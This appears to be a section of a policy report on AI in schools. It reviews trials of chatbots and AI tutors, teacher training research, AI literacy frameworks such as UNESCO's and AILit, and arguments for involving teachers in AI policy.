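In the Nigerian trial, teachers supervised pupils who used a chatbot to study English. De Simone and colleagues invited first-year senior secondary pupils, typically aged 15, at nine public schools in Benin City to join an after-school programme in June and July 2024, and chose participants by lottery from those who were interested. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Pupils worked in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4.

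Teachers took a three-day course on how the chatbot worked, how to supervise pupils who used it, and its risks, including invented facts and bias. They opened each session with a prompt on a topic from the national curriculum, then walked around the room and kept pupils on task rather than teaching the topic directly. The prompts asked the chatbot to act as a tutor and used names and customs familiar in southern Nigeria. The programme's session guides supplied these prompts, so the trial is mainly about teachers guiding a tool that others had designed.

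The programme had an effect of 0.24 on English and 0.31 on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. The effect of 0.21 on the schools' end-of-year English exam is more convincing. The schools ran that exam independently, and it covered much more than the programme's six weeks of topics, so the effect can't be due only to a test that suited the programme.

The programme probably helped, but the size of these gains is uncertain for two reasons. First, 422 of the 657 pupils who won a place took the final test (64%), compared with 337 of the 671 in the comparison group (50%). If different kinds of pupils missed the test in each group, the comparison is no longer fair. De Simone and colleagues tested how much this could matter and still found a positive effect under cautious assumptions. Second, the overall effect depends heavily on one large school, and without it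 the figure falls from 0.31 to 0.16.

The World Bank's comparison with "1.5 to 2 years" of ordinary schooling implies that a Nigerian pupil normally gains only about 0.16 standard deviations in a year, so the chatbot's effect looks large partly because pupils learn little in ordinary lessons. The projection that a full year of sessions would produce gains of between 1.2 and 2.2 standard deviations assumes that pupils would keep improving at the same rate throughout, which would be very unusual.

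It's even harder to say what the teachers contributed. The comparison group had no after-school sessions, while the programme's pupils got up to 18 extra hours of English, or about 13 at the average attendance rate, along with a computer, a chatbot, structured prompts and a trained adult. De Simone and colleagues argue that extra time with a teacher can't be the whole explanation, because human tutoring usually achieves little in groups this large. They credit the combination of chatbot, prompts and teacher. That is reasonable, but to confirm it, a trial would need one group with the chatbot and no teacher, and another with a teacher and no chatbot.

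Earlier evidence from India suggests that the after-school format may matter as much as generative AI. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial by Muralidharan and colleagues (2019) of after-school teaching with software that adjusted to each pupil's level but was not a chatbot. Over four and a half months, the teaching raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi.

Nigerian pupils who already had higher marks or came from better-off families gained the most. Some of the poorer pupils had little or no experience of using a computer before the sessions. A similar programme in rural India or eastern Indonesia might therefore help all pupils but still widen the gap between them, unless teachers had time to teach basic computer skills first.

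### Newer trials with pupils

The number of trials is growing quickly. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800 on AI in schools. They concluded that AI usually improves pupils' work while they have it, that results are mixed once they no longer have it, and that tools with safeguards show more promise than general chatbots. The November update, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), included 52 such papers. Most of the growth was in research on tools for pupils, so evidence on tools for teachers is growing more slowly.

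Some newer trials avoid the problem of extra lesson time. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a Sierra Leone trial that assigned 48 maths classrooms either to use the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to carry on as usual. *One Click Away* covers a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils used Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches and doesn't give answers, during existing remedial maths sessions. These trials are better tests of whether AI improves on ordinary lessons, but they aren't designed to show whether a tool works better when teachers have shaped it, because every pupil with the tool gets the same version.

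Teachers can also contribute to the trials themselves. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), practitioners led parallel randomised trials of Medly, an AI tutor, in biology, chemistry and physics for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. The trials compared Medly with pupils' usual independent revision, which is the choice a school faces. According to Khanna, evaluation is one of the stages in which Cambridge wants teachers to take part, and a small school trial is a much stronger way to do that than a satisfaction survey.

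### Advice to tutors while they teach

An AI tool can also help less experienced teachers draw on experienced teachers' knowledge. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Tutor CoPilot* with an American company whose tutors teach maths by text chat. The researchers had recorded experienced educators thinking aloud about pupils' mistakes, and used the recordings to adapt a large language model. Only the tutors dealt with the AI directly. When a pupil gave a wrong answer, the tutor could click a button to see several suggested replies, then use, edit or ignore them.

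The trial ran from 27 March to 17 May 2024 in a school district in the southern United States, with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils, most of them from poorer families. The researchers randomly assigned tutors to work with or without the tool. Pupils passed the short test at the end of a session 66% of the time when their tutor had the tool and 62% of the time without it, an effect size of about 0.08. Among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it.

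The tool also led tutors to ask pupils to explain their reasoning more often and to give generic praise, such as "That's a good try!", less often. But Wang and colleagues found no significant improvement in pupils' maths scores at the end of the year. The trial was not well suited to finding one, since it lasted only seven weeks and pupils moved between tutors with and without the tool. The researchers roughly estimate that a full year would add 0.024, much less than the median education programme achieves.

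The comparison group had no AI at all, so the trial can't show whether the experts' reasoning made the difference or whether an ordinary chatbot would have done as well. In earlier work, the researchers found that their method produced replies closer to an expert's than standard prompting did, but that finding doesn't cover what pupils learned. Tutors were still useful for filtering the AI's suggestions. Some complained that the suggestions were "too smart" for the children and had to simplify them.

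Tutor CoPilot cost about $20 per tutor a year. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an estimate of at least $4,800 per teacher for a year of coaching in the United States. But a coach works with a teacher on whole lessons, while Tutor CoPilot suggests single replies in a text chat. It's also not known whether tutors keep their better habits when they lose access to the tool. If they don't, the tool is a substitute for training, and a ministry would have to keep paying for it.

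### What lesson-planning trials measured

In the British poll, more teachers said AI had lightened their workload than said it had shortened their hours. Two English trials measured planning time more carefully. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in English schools, commissioned both, and the National Foundation for Educational Research carried them out. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) covers secondary science teachers who used the version of ChatGPT available that summer. *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* (EEF, October 2026) reports the later trial, which tested Aila, a planning assistant from Oak National Academy built around the English national curriculum.

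| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
| When | Ten weeks, summer 2024 | Ten weeks, autumn 2025 |
| Teachers | 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools | 464 teachers in 108 primary schools |
| Comparison group | Asked to use no generative AI | Asked not to use Aila, but free to use other AI |
| Weekly planning time with the tool | 56 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Weekly planning time without it | 81.5 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
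| Saving | 25 minutes | 49 minutes |

The first trial covered only science lessons for pupils aged about 11 to 13, which explains the short planning times. An expert panel that did not know how teachers had made their materials found no difference in quality between the groups. The results concern only teachers' time and materials, so they do not show whether pupils' learning changed.

Teachers in the first trial also had an online guide, so the 25-minute saving came from ChatGPT and the guide together. The management consultancy Bain & Company developed the guide, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, and schools gave input, according to Education Business. The saving can't be credited to the schools' input, because no group used ChatGPT without the guide, and teachers consulted the guide less and less over the weeks.

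Use of the tools fell during both trials. In the Aila group, 81% of teachers tried the tool at least once, but fewer than one in five felt it had meaningfully influenced their teaching and planning. Many experienced teachers preferred to adapt lessons they already had, while Aila was mainly for planning new ones. Teachers might have pointed out this mismatch before the tool was built, though the trial did not test this.

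New teachers and those less sure of their subject were more likely to save time with Aila, just as the weakest tutors gained most from Tutor CoPilot. These results complicate the case for asking teachers which tools to buy. A ministry will usually invite experienced, respected teachers onto a panel, and they may reject a planning tool that is of little use to them but would have helped a nervous first-year colleague. The panel would therefore need to include some new teachers.

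### Whether guidance helps by itself

A trial can isolate the effect of guidance by giving everyone the same AI but only some people the guidance. Franco and colleagues ran such a trial in 2026 with 572 students at the University of Nottingham, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. The students had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice. Some could only browse the web, some could use ChatGPT freely, and some had ChatGPT with brief written advice on using it to learn. In a test without AI, neither ChatGPT group differed significantly from the web-only group (the effect was 0.04 for free use and −0.12 for use with advice).

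This result is discouraging for anybody who hopes that a one-page handout will solve the problem. It is much less discouraging for teachers, since a paragraph of advice to university students is a weak substitute for a teacher who knows a class and can see who is copying. It may also matter that the safeguard in the Turkish trial was part of the chatbot, so pupils had to make an effort to get around it, whereas the Nottingham students could ignore the advice.

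A trial of guidance for teachers is due to start in February 2027 in English colleges for students aged 16 to 19. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes a trial in which some departments will get a short digital guide to Copilot, while others will plan as usual with whatever AI they already use. Because both groups can use AI, any difference should come from the guide. The Behavioural Insights Team wrote the guide with advice from teachers in such colleges and will also evaluate the trial, which is not ideal. The trial will measure planning time and the quality of materials, so even a clear success would not show whether students learn more.

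### Courses, coaching and cascades

Research on teachers' professional learning in general is older and larger, and it fills some of the gap. Most of it concerns reading and maths, and none of the studies below is about AI, but getting teachers to change what they do in class is about as hard whatever the training covers.

Coaching has some of the best results. A coach typically watches a teacher's lessons, discusses them with her and returns to see what has changed. *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement* (Kraft, Blazar and Hogan, 2018) combined 60 studies, mostly from the United States, and found average effects of 0.49 standard deviations on the quality of teaching and 0.18 on pupils' results. Effects were much weaker in large programmes than in small ones, probably in part because it is hard to find many good coaches.

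Training courses have a weaker record. In *Does Teacher Training Actually Work?*, Loyalka and colleagues (2019) evaluated a national training programme in China and found no improvement in teaching or pupils' results after a year, even when teachers received follow-up. A ministry that judged the programme by attendance would have considered it a success. Teachers described the content as too theoretical and the sessions as too passive.

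In *How to Improve Teaching Practice?*, Cilliers and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of training primary teachers in South Africa. Both groups received the same lesson plans and reading materials, but one attended central training sessions and the other had coaches who visited their classrooms. After two years, pupils' reading had improved by 0.12 standard deviations with central training and 0.24 with coaching. Because the materials were the same, the difference must come from how the teachers were trained.

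A later South African trial of coaching for teachers of English is especially relevant to governments that are moving training online. In *Can Virtual Replace In-Person Coaching?* (2022), Cilliers and colleagues compared coaches who visited schools with coaches who worked at a distance. After three years, visits had raised pupils' spoken English by 0.31 standard deviations and their reading in English by 0.13. Virtual coaching raised spoken English by 0.12 and had no effect on reading in English. It also worsened pupils' literacy in their home language, apparently because English took time from it. The technology worked well enough, but teachers seem to have missed the support, and perhaps also the pressure, of a coach who visited in person.

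India's online pilot and Indonesia's Ruang GTK channel, as officials have described them, look more like courses than either kind of coaching. They may still be worth having, since they cost little and some teachers will learn from them. But a certificate course on its own is one of the less successful formats for changing teaching.

*Mainstreaming an Effective Intervention* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) reports on attempts to spread a teaching method through government schools in four Indian states. The method, developed by the education charity Pratham, groups children by what they can already do. In Bihar and Uttarakhand, teachers liked the training but didn't adopt the method in their ordinary lessons. In Haryana, Pratham trained government staff to support the teachers, and schools set aside an hour a day for the method. Pupils' language scores there rose by 0.15 standard deviations.

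The Haryana programme was a form of cascade training, so cascades can succeed, but one in Uganda did less well. Kerwin and Thornton (2021), in *Making the Grade*, found that a Ugandan literacy programme raised reading scores by 0.64 standard deviations when its own experts trained and supported the teachers. A cheaper version, in which government staff passed on the training, produced no statistically significant gain in reading and made some writing skills worse. The cheaper version also left out some materials, so the cascade may not be the only cause of the weaker results.

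In Haryana, visits continued after the training and teachers had a fixed time to use it. A cascade of short courses usually lacks both. The Indian AI curriculum for Classes 3 to 5 does not obviously have either, because teachers fit the new puzzles into their existing maths lessons. Its designers could easily add a fixed hour, although this would make the time taken from other subjects more visible.

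Regular visits are much harder to provide. If one coach can support 40 teachers, which is a guess, a million Indian teachers would need 25,000 coaches. NCERT's recent course for its revised textbooks produced just over 100 master trainers. Indonesia might find it easier to begin, because its teachers already meet in local working groups and an experienced member could visit colleagues' lessons between meetings. Her school would need someone to cover her own class during those visits.

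## What critical AI literacy means and whether it can be taught

Besides training teachers, a ministry has to decide what they should teach. The Cambridge report's answer is critical AI literacy. A pupil who gets a useful summary out of a chatbot knows how to operate it. If she can also explain that it produces text from statistical patterns in its training data, she knows something about how it works. But she may never have asked whom it serves or whether she should be using it, and the word "critical" adds these questions.

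A person can have any of these abilities without the others. A pupil who has never heard of machine learning may ask who profits from a system when a good programmer takes no interest in the question. Technical knowledge still helps, because it is hard to explain why a chatbot tends to use one kind of English without knowing that people selected the examples it was trained on.

The OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the German edition of a new AI literacy framework, states that using AI tools does not by itself build the abilities the framework describes. It cites a European survey in which 88% of 13- to 15-year-olds used AI tools for learning and creative tasks at least a few times a week, but the figure does not show how many could tell when an answer was wrong.

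Pugalee and Heafner (2025) think schools' focus on how to operate AI is crowding out critical and ethical reasoning. They count a pupil's conscious decision not to use AI as part of AI literacy. Tench (2026), in *Agency-Centered Framework for AI Literacy*, agrees that knowing how AI works and how to use it is not enough, and adds that literacy includes understanding the business models behind it. A pupil who knows that a company earns more the longer she uses its app has a reason to be wary when the app flatters her.

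### The UNESCO and OECD frameworks

UNESCO launched two AI competency frameworks in 2024, one for students and one for teachers (UNESCO New Zealand, *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers*). The OECD and the European Commission released a draft framework for schools in May 2025. They launched the final version, known as AILit, on 18 June 2026, after more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries had commented on the draft (Rowe, 2026, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*). None of the three frameworks is binding on any government.

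| | UNESCO, for students | UNESCO, for teachers | AILit, for pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Human-centred mindset; ethics of AI; AI techniques and applications; AI system design | Human-centred mindset; ethics of AI; AI foundations and applications; AI pedagogy; AI for professional learning | Engage with AI; Create with AI; Manage AI; Shape AI |
| Competences | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| Levels | Understand, apply, create | Acquire, deepen, create | Basic, intermediate, advanced |

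The totals are not comparable. In UNESCO's student framework, each competence belongs to one level, so four parts at three levels make 12 competences. In AILit, every competence has all three levels, which makes 57 stages. The AILit website gives a classroom example for each. AILit's levels are not tied to ages because pupils start with different experience. This is sensible, but a curriculum body still has to work out what a pupil in Class 6 should be able to do.

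Only UNESCO has a separate list of competences for teachers. At its highest level of ethics, teachers help create ethical rules for AI, which is close to Cambridge's demand that they take part in policy. AILit has a chapter on teachers' role but no competences for them. In that chapter, the OECD and the Commission warn that asking teachers to add AI literacy without time and money for training will make existing burdens worse. Almost 40% of teachers in OECD school systems had some training on AI in 2024.

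The frameworks also differ in how early pupils learn about power. UNESCO's entry-level competence on human agency includes the idea that people lead AI and that its makers' decisions affect everyone else's rights and lives. In AILit, pupils at the basic level learn that training data can contain bias, and at the intermediate level that biased data or design can produce unfair results for some groups. They don't analyse how companies and institutions may build AI to serve their own interests until the advanced level. A school that never reaches that level would teach bias as a technical fault, and its pupils might not ask whether anybody benefits from it.

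AILit is clearer about refusing AI. Rowe describes limiting or refusing it as a choice that can be responsible and informed, and the first competence under "Manage AI" is deciding whether a task calls for AI. In the system design part of UNESCO's student framework, pupils similarly consider whether AI is appropriate for a problem before they try to build anything.

In both frameworks, refusal is mostly a personal decision about a task. A pupil can write her essay without a chatbot, but she can't decline to have a machine mark her speaking test, or remove the chatbot that a supplier added to her reading app. AILit comes closest to addressing this problem in "Shape AI", where pupils propose improvements to a system, and in a statement that AI systems should be audited and regulated. Pupils would also benefit from learning how to complain about a tool their school has already bought.

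### A lesson on "prepone"

Two 45-minute English lessons could start with the pupil in Chennai whose chatbot replaced "prepone" with "bring forward". The teacher prepares twelve sentences. Four contain ordinary Indian English, such as "Can we prepone the meeting?" or "My brother passed out of college last year", meaning he graduated. Another four contain words typical of Britain or America, such as "fortnight" and "gotten". The last four contain plain mistakes, such as "He go to school yesterday". She enters all twelve into a chatbot with the request "Correct my English", repeats this twice in new conversations, and prints the answers.

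| What pupils do | AILit competence it trains |
|---|---|
| Predict which sentences the chatbot will change, agree on what fair treatment would look like, then count the changes in each group | Shape AI 2: evaluate a system using defined criteria and test cases |
| Look up the changed words in a dictionary that records Indian English, and keep, adapt or reject each correction | Engage with AI 3: decide whether to accept, revise or reject what AI produces |
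| Compare the answers with those to another request, "Correct my mistakes but keep my Indian English" | Create with AI 3: direct an AI system to get useful feedback |
| Explain the results without saying that the chatbot "thinks" Indian English is wrong | Engage with AI 2: describe how AI works without common misconceptions |
| Discuss who gains and who loses if millions of writers accept the same changes | Engage with AI 6: explain how AI could amplify bias in society |
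| Decide whether to use the chatbot for a message to a cousin, a letter to a Chennai newspaper and an application to a British university | Manage AI 1: decide whether a task calls for AI |

The British and American words make this a fair test. Over the three runs, each group of four sentences can be changed up to 12 times. If the chatbot changes the Indian sentences 9 times and the British and American ones twice, pupils have some evidence that it treats the varieties unequally. If the counts are 9 and 8, it may simply prefer a neutral international style. It is worth telling the class that four sentences per group are too few to settle the matter.

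A current chatbot might well leave "prepone" alone. If it does, the pupils' predictions were wrong, and they have learned to test a suspicion before repeating it. They may also want to ask the chatbot why it made a change. It will generate a fluent explanation in the same way as its other answers, so pupils shouldn't treat the explanation as a record of what happened inside the system.

The teacher also has to tell pupils that some examiners would mark "prepone" as an error, so that they can make an informed choice. A pupil may then reasonably use "bring forward" in an exam and "prepone" everywhere else.

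The lesson is harder to prepare in Indonesia, where most people learn English as a foreign language and dictionaries record less of the local usage. "Handphone", for a mobile phone, is a good example because it is common across South-East Asia. "I already eat" is more difficult because it could be a local habit or a learner's mistake, and the class would have to discuss who is entitled to decide. Names are useful too, because many Indonesians have no family name. "Dear Mrs Siti" can therefore be a polite way to begin a letter, and a chatbot that asked for a surname would be wrong about Indonesia rather than about English. Since the teacher prints the answers, the lesson could probably go ahead even if the ministers' decree bans pupils from using chatbots.

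### Asking pupils or testing them

The easiest way to measure AI literacy is to ask pupils how much they agree with statements such as "I can recognise bias in AI". A performance test would show them something new, perhaps a chatbot's corrections to a Nigerian pupil's letter, and ask which they would accept and why. *A Systematic Review of AI Literacy Scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 13 scales based on self-rating and only three on performance. Nobody had checked whether any of the 16 worked equally well across cultures, so an Indian ministry that borrowed one could not be sure what the results meant.

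Self-ratings are risky here, since pupils in the Turkish trial misjudged how a chatbot had affected their learning. Good lessons might even lower the ratings, because a pupil who discovers how convincing a wrong answer can be may become less confident in her judgement as it improves.

A performance test must also avoid rewarding general distrust. If five of ten corrections are good and five are bad, a pupil who rejects them all scores five, the same as one who accepts them all. Only pupils who can tell good corrections from bad ones will score higher.

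The OECD plans to run the largest test so far in 2029, when its PISA survey of 15-year-olds will include media and AI literacy for the first time. According to the OECD and the European Union, it will assess how well pupils can critically navigate digital media that AI increasingly influences. This is broader than AILit because it covers media in general. Pupils are due to work in a simulated environment with search, social media and generative AI tools, so they will have to carry out tasks as well as describe them.

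PISA will be more useful to Indonesia, which has taken part since the survey began, than to India, which has mostly stayed out. Even in Indonesia, it will not show whether a particular lesson worked, because countries differ in many other ways. It may still influence what schools teach, since ministries pay attention to their PISA rankings.

### What trials of lessons have found

The most encouraging evidence comes from lessons on a related skill, judging whether information is true. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with about 13,500 pupils in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. The researchers worked with a state government agency to teach a four-month course on health misinformation. Pupils who were offered the course became significantly better at telling true information from false. Four months later they were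 still better at this, including with political claims, which the course had not covered. Their parents had improved too.

A shorter course also worked in the United States. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) compared 499 high-school pupils in classes that did or did not receive six 50-minute lessons. The lessons taught a habit of professional fact-checkers, who leave an unfamiliar website to see what others say about it before they read on. Pupils who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online content. The researchers matched the classes rather than assigning them at random, so this is weaker evidence than the Bihar experiment.

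Chatbots make the American method harder to apply. Pupils can look up who owns a website, but a chatbot's answer may not come with a source, so they have to check the claim itself. The habit of looking elsewhere before trusting something should carry over to chatbots, though neither study tested this.

Lessons about AI itself have been tested less rigorously. *Integrating Ethics and Career Futures with Technical Learning* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a 30-hour workshop for American middle-school pupils on how AI works, its ethics and its effect on careers. Afterwards most pupils had a general understanding of the main concepts, and they could identify bias and describe ways to reduce it. But there was no comparison group, and pupils who sign up for a workshop on AI are likely to be unusually interested in it. The result shows that children of that age can learn the material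 under good conditions, but not whether they would learn it in a class of 45 with a teacher who is new to the subject.

The final test in the Nigerian after-school programme included knowledge of AI, but the trial can't separate the effect of teaching about AI from the effect of the extra sessions. Students could also know facts about AI without questioning it.

Short written advice seems to be too little, since it had no measurable effect on students' learning in the Nottingham trial. The American course took only five hours in total, while CBSE's curriculum gives AI 20 hours a year in Classes 6 to 8. So time need not be an obstacle for those classes, if pupils spend enough of it judging real examples and not just learning definitions.

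The "prepone" lesson would be easy to test. A few dozen schools could draw lots to decide which classes take it this term and which take it next term. A month after the first group's lessons, all the pupils would judge the same unfamiliar set of corrections. The trial would cost very little, and few teachers would have reason to object, because every class would eventually get the lesson.

### Objections to teaching it

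Critics can fairly call the term vague. Since February 2025, European Union law has required companies and other organisations that provide or use AI to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) points out that the law defines AI literacy only as skills, knowledge and understanding. The OECD and the European Union themselves name the lack of a shared understanding of AI literacy as an obstacle in schools.

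AILit's 19 competences are a partial reply, since a teacher can see what each one looks like in a classroom. But they range from writing better prompts to comparing the energy use of AI systems, and teachers can choose which to prioritise. One school could spend the whole year on prompts and image generators and another on bias and persuasion, and both could say they were following AILit. A ministry that wants *critical* literacy should therefore name the competences it considers essential. Judging AI's answers, explaining who benefits from a system and deciding when not to use it would be a reasonable minimum.

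Another objection is that the lessons will soon be out of date. One of AILit's basic activities has pupils compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with their teacher's method. In the Turkish trial of 2023, the plain chatbot solved only about half of the problems correctly, so a class would soon have found an error. Pupils today might find every solution correct and conclude that checking is a waste of time. AILit also teaches as fact that AI only simulates critical thinking and originality. Philosophers disagree about this, and as AI systems improve, it becomes harder to teach as settled knowledge.

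The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), the English edition of the framework, presents the competences as a foundation that will last as the technology changes. This is plausible for many of them. "Should I accept this answer?" will still be a good question in 2035, even if the mistakes are subtler and the example has to come from local history instead of algebra. But someone has to keep replacing the examples, so a printed textbook is a poor place for them. Teachers who meet regularly, as Indonesia's do in local working groups, could swap new ones every term.

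The strongest objection in India and Indonesia is that AI literacy takes time from reading and mathematics. Rowe says people who commented on the draft wanted a flexible classroom resource, not an additional subject, and AILit places its activities inside existing lessons. The "prepone" lesson fits this model because pupils practise vocabulary, grammar and the difference between formal and informal writing. But the discussion of who gains and who loses teaches less English, and a teacher with an exam in three weeks might reasonably leave it out. Other activities, such as designing a tool to sort recyclable materials, would take more time from the subject whose lesson they use.

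Reading is also a practical prerequisite for AI literacy. A pupil who struggles to follow a paragraph can't check a chatbot's summary of it, however many lessons she has had on bias. In schools where many pupils read poorly, two periods of ordinary reading practice may improve their AI literacy more than two periods about AI, at least until they can easily read the chatbot's answers.

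## Whether involving teachers makes better policy: the arguments and other countries' experience

An official in a capital can't easily tell whether a particular class would gain more from two periods on AI or from two periods of reading, but the teacher of that class probably can. This is the simplest reason to involve teachers in AI policy. On its own it is too weak, because a ministry could also learn what teachers know by sending researchers into schools. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

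1. Teachers know things about classrooms that policymakers need and lack.
2. Teachers decide in practice what a policy becomes.
3. People carry out more willingly what they helped to make.
4. So a policy made with teachers will suit classrooms better, and more of it will reach pupils.

### What each step supports

Questionnaires would miss some of what teachers know, because nobody would think to ask about it. Taleemabad, a Pakistani education technology company, assumed that most of its teachers taught one grade at a time. Its designers then spent a month in schools, taking registers and phoning parents, and found teachers managing two, three or even all five grades in one room. Burgess (2026) uses this example in *Teachers-in-the-Lead*, a report for EdTech Hub, to argue that developers should start with teachers. It is a good example, but the company learned about the problem by working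 alongside teachers, who had not yet decided anything. Step 1 therefore supports close observation as much as it supports giving teachers a seat on a committee.

Step 2 comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, who wrote about front-line officials such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). They deal with the public directly, have more work than they can do properly and make many decisions that no supervisor sees. To cope, they invent routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these routines, taken together, are the policy the public actually gets.

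The same policy can have different effects depending on how teachers apply it. If a ministry requires pupils to declare any use of a chatbot in an essay, a teacher with 45 essays to mark could question every pupil who declares nothing, check five at random, or eventually stop asking. Teachers also act where there is no policy. In an EdTech Hub survey of more than 800 teachers in 29 low- and middle-income countries, which Burgess describes, 82% already used AI, although only 45% had reliable electricity, internet and devices at school.

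Lipsky's account does not automatically support giving teachers more influence. A minister might think they have enough, since they already decide so much. Their shortcuts can also hurt the people least able to complain. For example, a teacher short of time may suspect the pupil whose English is usually weak and never question the fluent one. But the account does show that a policy which ignores teachers' workload will change on its way to the classroom, so it is better to find out how before issuing it.

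The best-known experiment on step 3 took place in an American pyjama factory in the 1940s. Lester Coch and John French compared groups of workers whose jobs were about to change. When everyone in a group helped plan the change, output soon rose above its old level and nobody quit. When managers simply announced the change, output stayed low and 17% of the workers left within 40 days. But the groups were small, and a later experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory found no effect on output.

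In the pyjama factory, managers had chosen the aim and workers helped only with the method. That kind of involvement may make people more willing without making the policy better. If teachers help to write a bad rule on chatbots and then enforce it with conviction, pupils are worse off than if teachers had ignored it. So the conclusion in step 4 depends heavily on step 1, and on teachers being involved early enough to change the aim.

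### A claim of right

Another argument for involving teachers, which doesn't depend on results, is that governments have already agreed to it. On 5 October 1966 an intergovernmental conference in Paris adopted the Recommendation concerning the Status of Teachers, which UNESCO had prepared with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. The governments agreed that teachers' organisations should be "associated with the determination of educational policy". They also agreed that teachers should have the essential role in choosing and adapting teaching material, and should take part in developing new courses, textbooks and teaching aids. Although the delegates can't have had chatbots in mind, the wording covers a chatbot that comments on essays, because it is a teaching aid.

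An experiment finding that policies made with teachers were no better than others would undermine the four-step argument but not this one, just as citizens don't lose the vote when economists show that they choose badly.

The claim has limited force in practice because governments do not ratify a recommendation as they would a treaty, and no court can enforce it. The Recommendation's phrase "associated with" is about as vague as the Cambridge report's "stronger voice". It is more specific in saying that teachers' organisations should speak for them, so a ministry that invited enthusiastic teachers but ignored the unions would not be following it. Parents and pupils also have claims, since the policies affect them, and teachers' right to take part does not entitle them to make the final decision.

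Governments still readily accept the general principle. Delegations from nearly 20 school systems agreed in Tallinn in March 2026 that teachers are central to good education, but differed on how, and how far, to bring AI into classrooms, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Education Summit concludes with teacher-centred commitments as OECD praises Estonia* (2026).

### EdTech Hub's three pilots

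EdTech Hub makes a bolder claim than Cambridge. In the summary of her report, Burgess describes teachers' engagement as a "necessary condition" for AI to have an effective and equitable impact in education. In the body, she instead hypothesises that teaching, teachers' well-being and pupils' learning will improve if teachers have a meaningful part in shaping how AI is used. A single tool that helped pupils without any teacher having shaped it would refute the claim in the summary, but not the hypothesis in the body.

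The evidence comes from three pilots, which EdTech Hub calls sandboxes. Each lasted about four months.

| | Pakistan | Rwanda | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Taleemabad | Rising Academies | Aga Khan Foundation |
| Teachers | 17 at first, later about 200 | 13, with 4 school leaders | 28 |
| Tool | Lesson Genie, a WhatsApp chatbot that plans lessons for several grades at once | Tari, a WhatsApp chatbot that advises on lessons | None at first; teachers built prototypes |
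| What changed because of teachers | Plans in Urdu as well as English, a check on textbook pages, timings for each activity | A translation feature, and a local teacher's voice in place of an American accent | The aim itself, from learning with colleagues to preparing lessons |

The Rwandan pilot is the most instructive. Since 2019, primary schools there have had to teach in English, which many teachers learned late. The developers expected teachers to plan lessons with Tari, but some used it in private to practise their English pronunciation before the pupils arrived, and 30–40% of conversations now include a request for translation. An official survey might well have missed this, since few people want to tell their employer that they struggle with the language they teach in. But the developers first noticed it in the usage data and then visited schools to check, so the discovery again came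 partly from observing what teachers did.

Burgess reports that planning time in Pakistan fell from around an hour to one or two minutes. The hour is teachers' own estimate, while the minute or two covers only the time the chatbot takes to produce a plan, which the teacher then has to read and adapt. Lesson Genie produced only 514 plans in about 100 days, or fewer than three per teacher. Even if each plan had saved a full hour, the average teacher would have gained about two and a half hours over that period. Many teachers joined partway through, so the tool may look better after a full year.

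The Tanzanian teams were supposed to use AI to strengthen weekly meetings at which teachers learn from each other, but most ended up using it to prepare lessons. Attendance at the meetings rose by 56% in one experiment and doubled in another, though Burgess warns that several things changed at once. She regards the teachers' change of aim as the hypothesis "playing out exactly as intended". But if the hypothesis succeeds whether teachers follow the plan or drop it, it is hard to see what could count against it.

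Those teachers mostly used ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM, which nobody in their district had helped to design. This weakens the claim that teachers have to shape the tools, but it is consistent with the claim that they should decide what to use them for. Letting teachers decide this is also much cheaper for a ministry than involving them in design.

None of the pilots had a comparison group or measured what pupils learned, and Burgess says direct evidence on learning is still missing. EdTech Hub had also picked partners with a record of working closely with teachers. A fairer test would be easy to set up in Pakistan, where Taleemabad could give half of a new group of schools the current Lesson Genie and the other half the version from before teachers asked for changes.

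Tanzania requires lesson plans on paper, so teachers who had produced a plan with AI then had to copy it out by hand. Co-design with a developer cannot remove that rule, but a teacher on a ministry committee could easily have pointed it out. This finding doesn't depend on a comparison group, and it is the best support in the three pilots for Cambridge's first demand because it concerns policy rather than a product.

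### Doubts about the teachers

Teachers who advise ministries may have more experience of technology, or more enthusiasm for it, than their colleagues. *Insights from early adopters of artificial intelligence in schools*, a study by the English inspectorate Ofsted, describes "AI champions" who won their colleagues' support. Most were teachers with earlier experience of technology, and others were just keen. A head nominating someone for a national panel will naturally send the champion. The Tanzanian teachers had also volunteered, and already belonged to an innovation programme.

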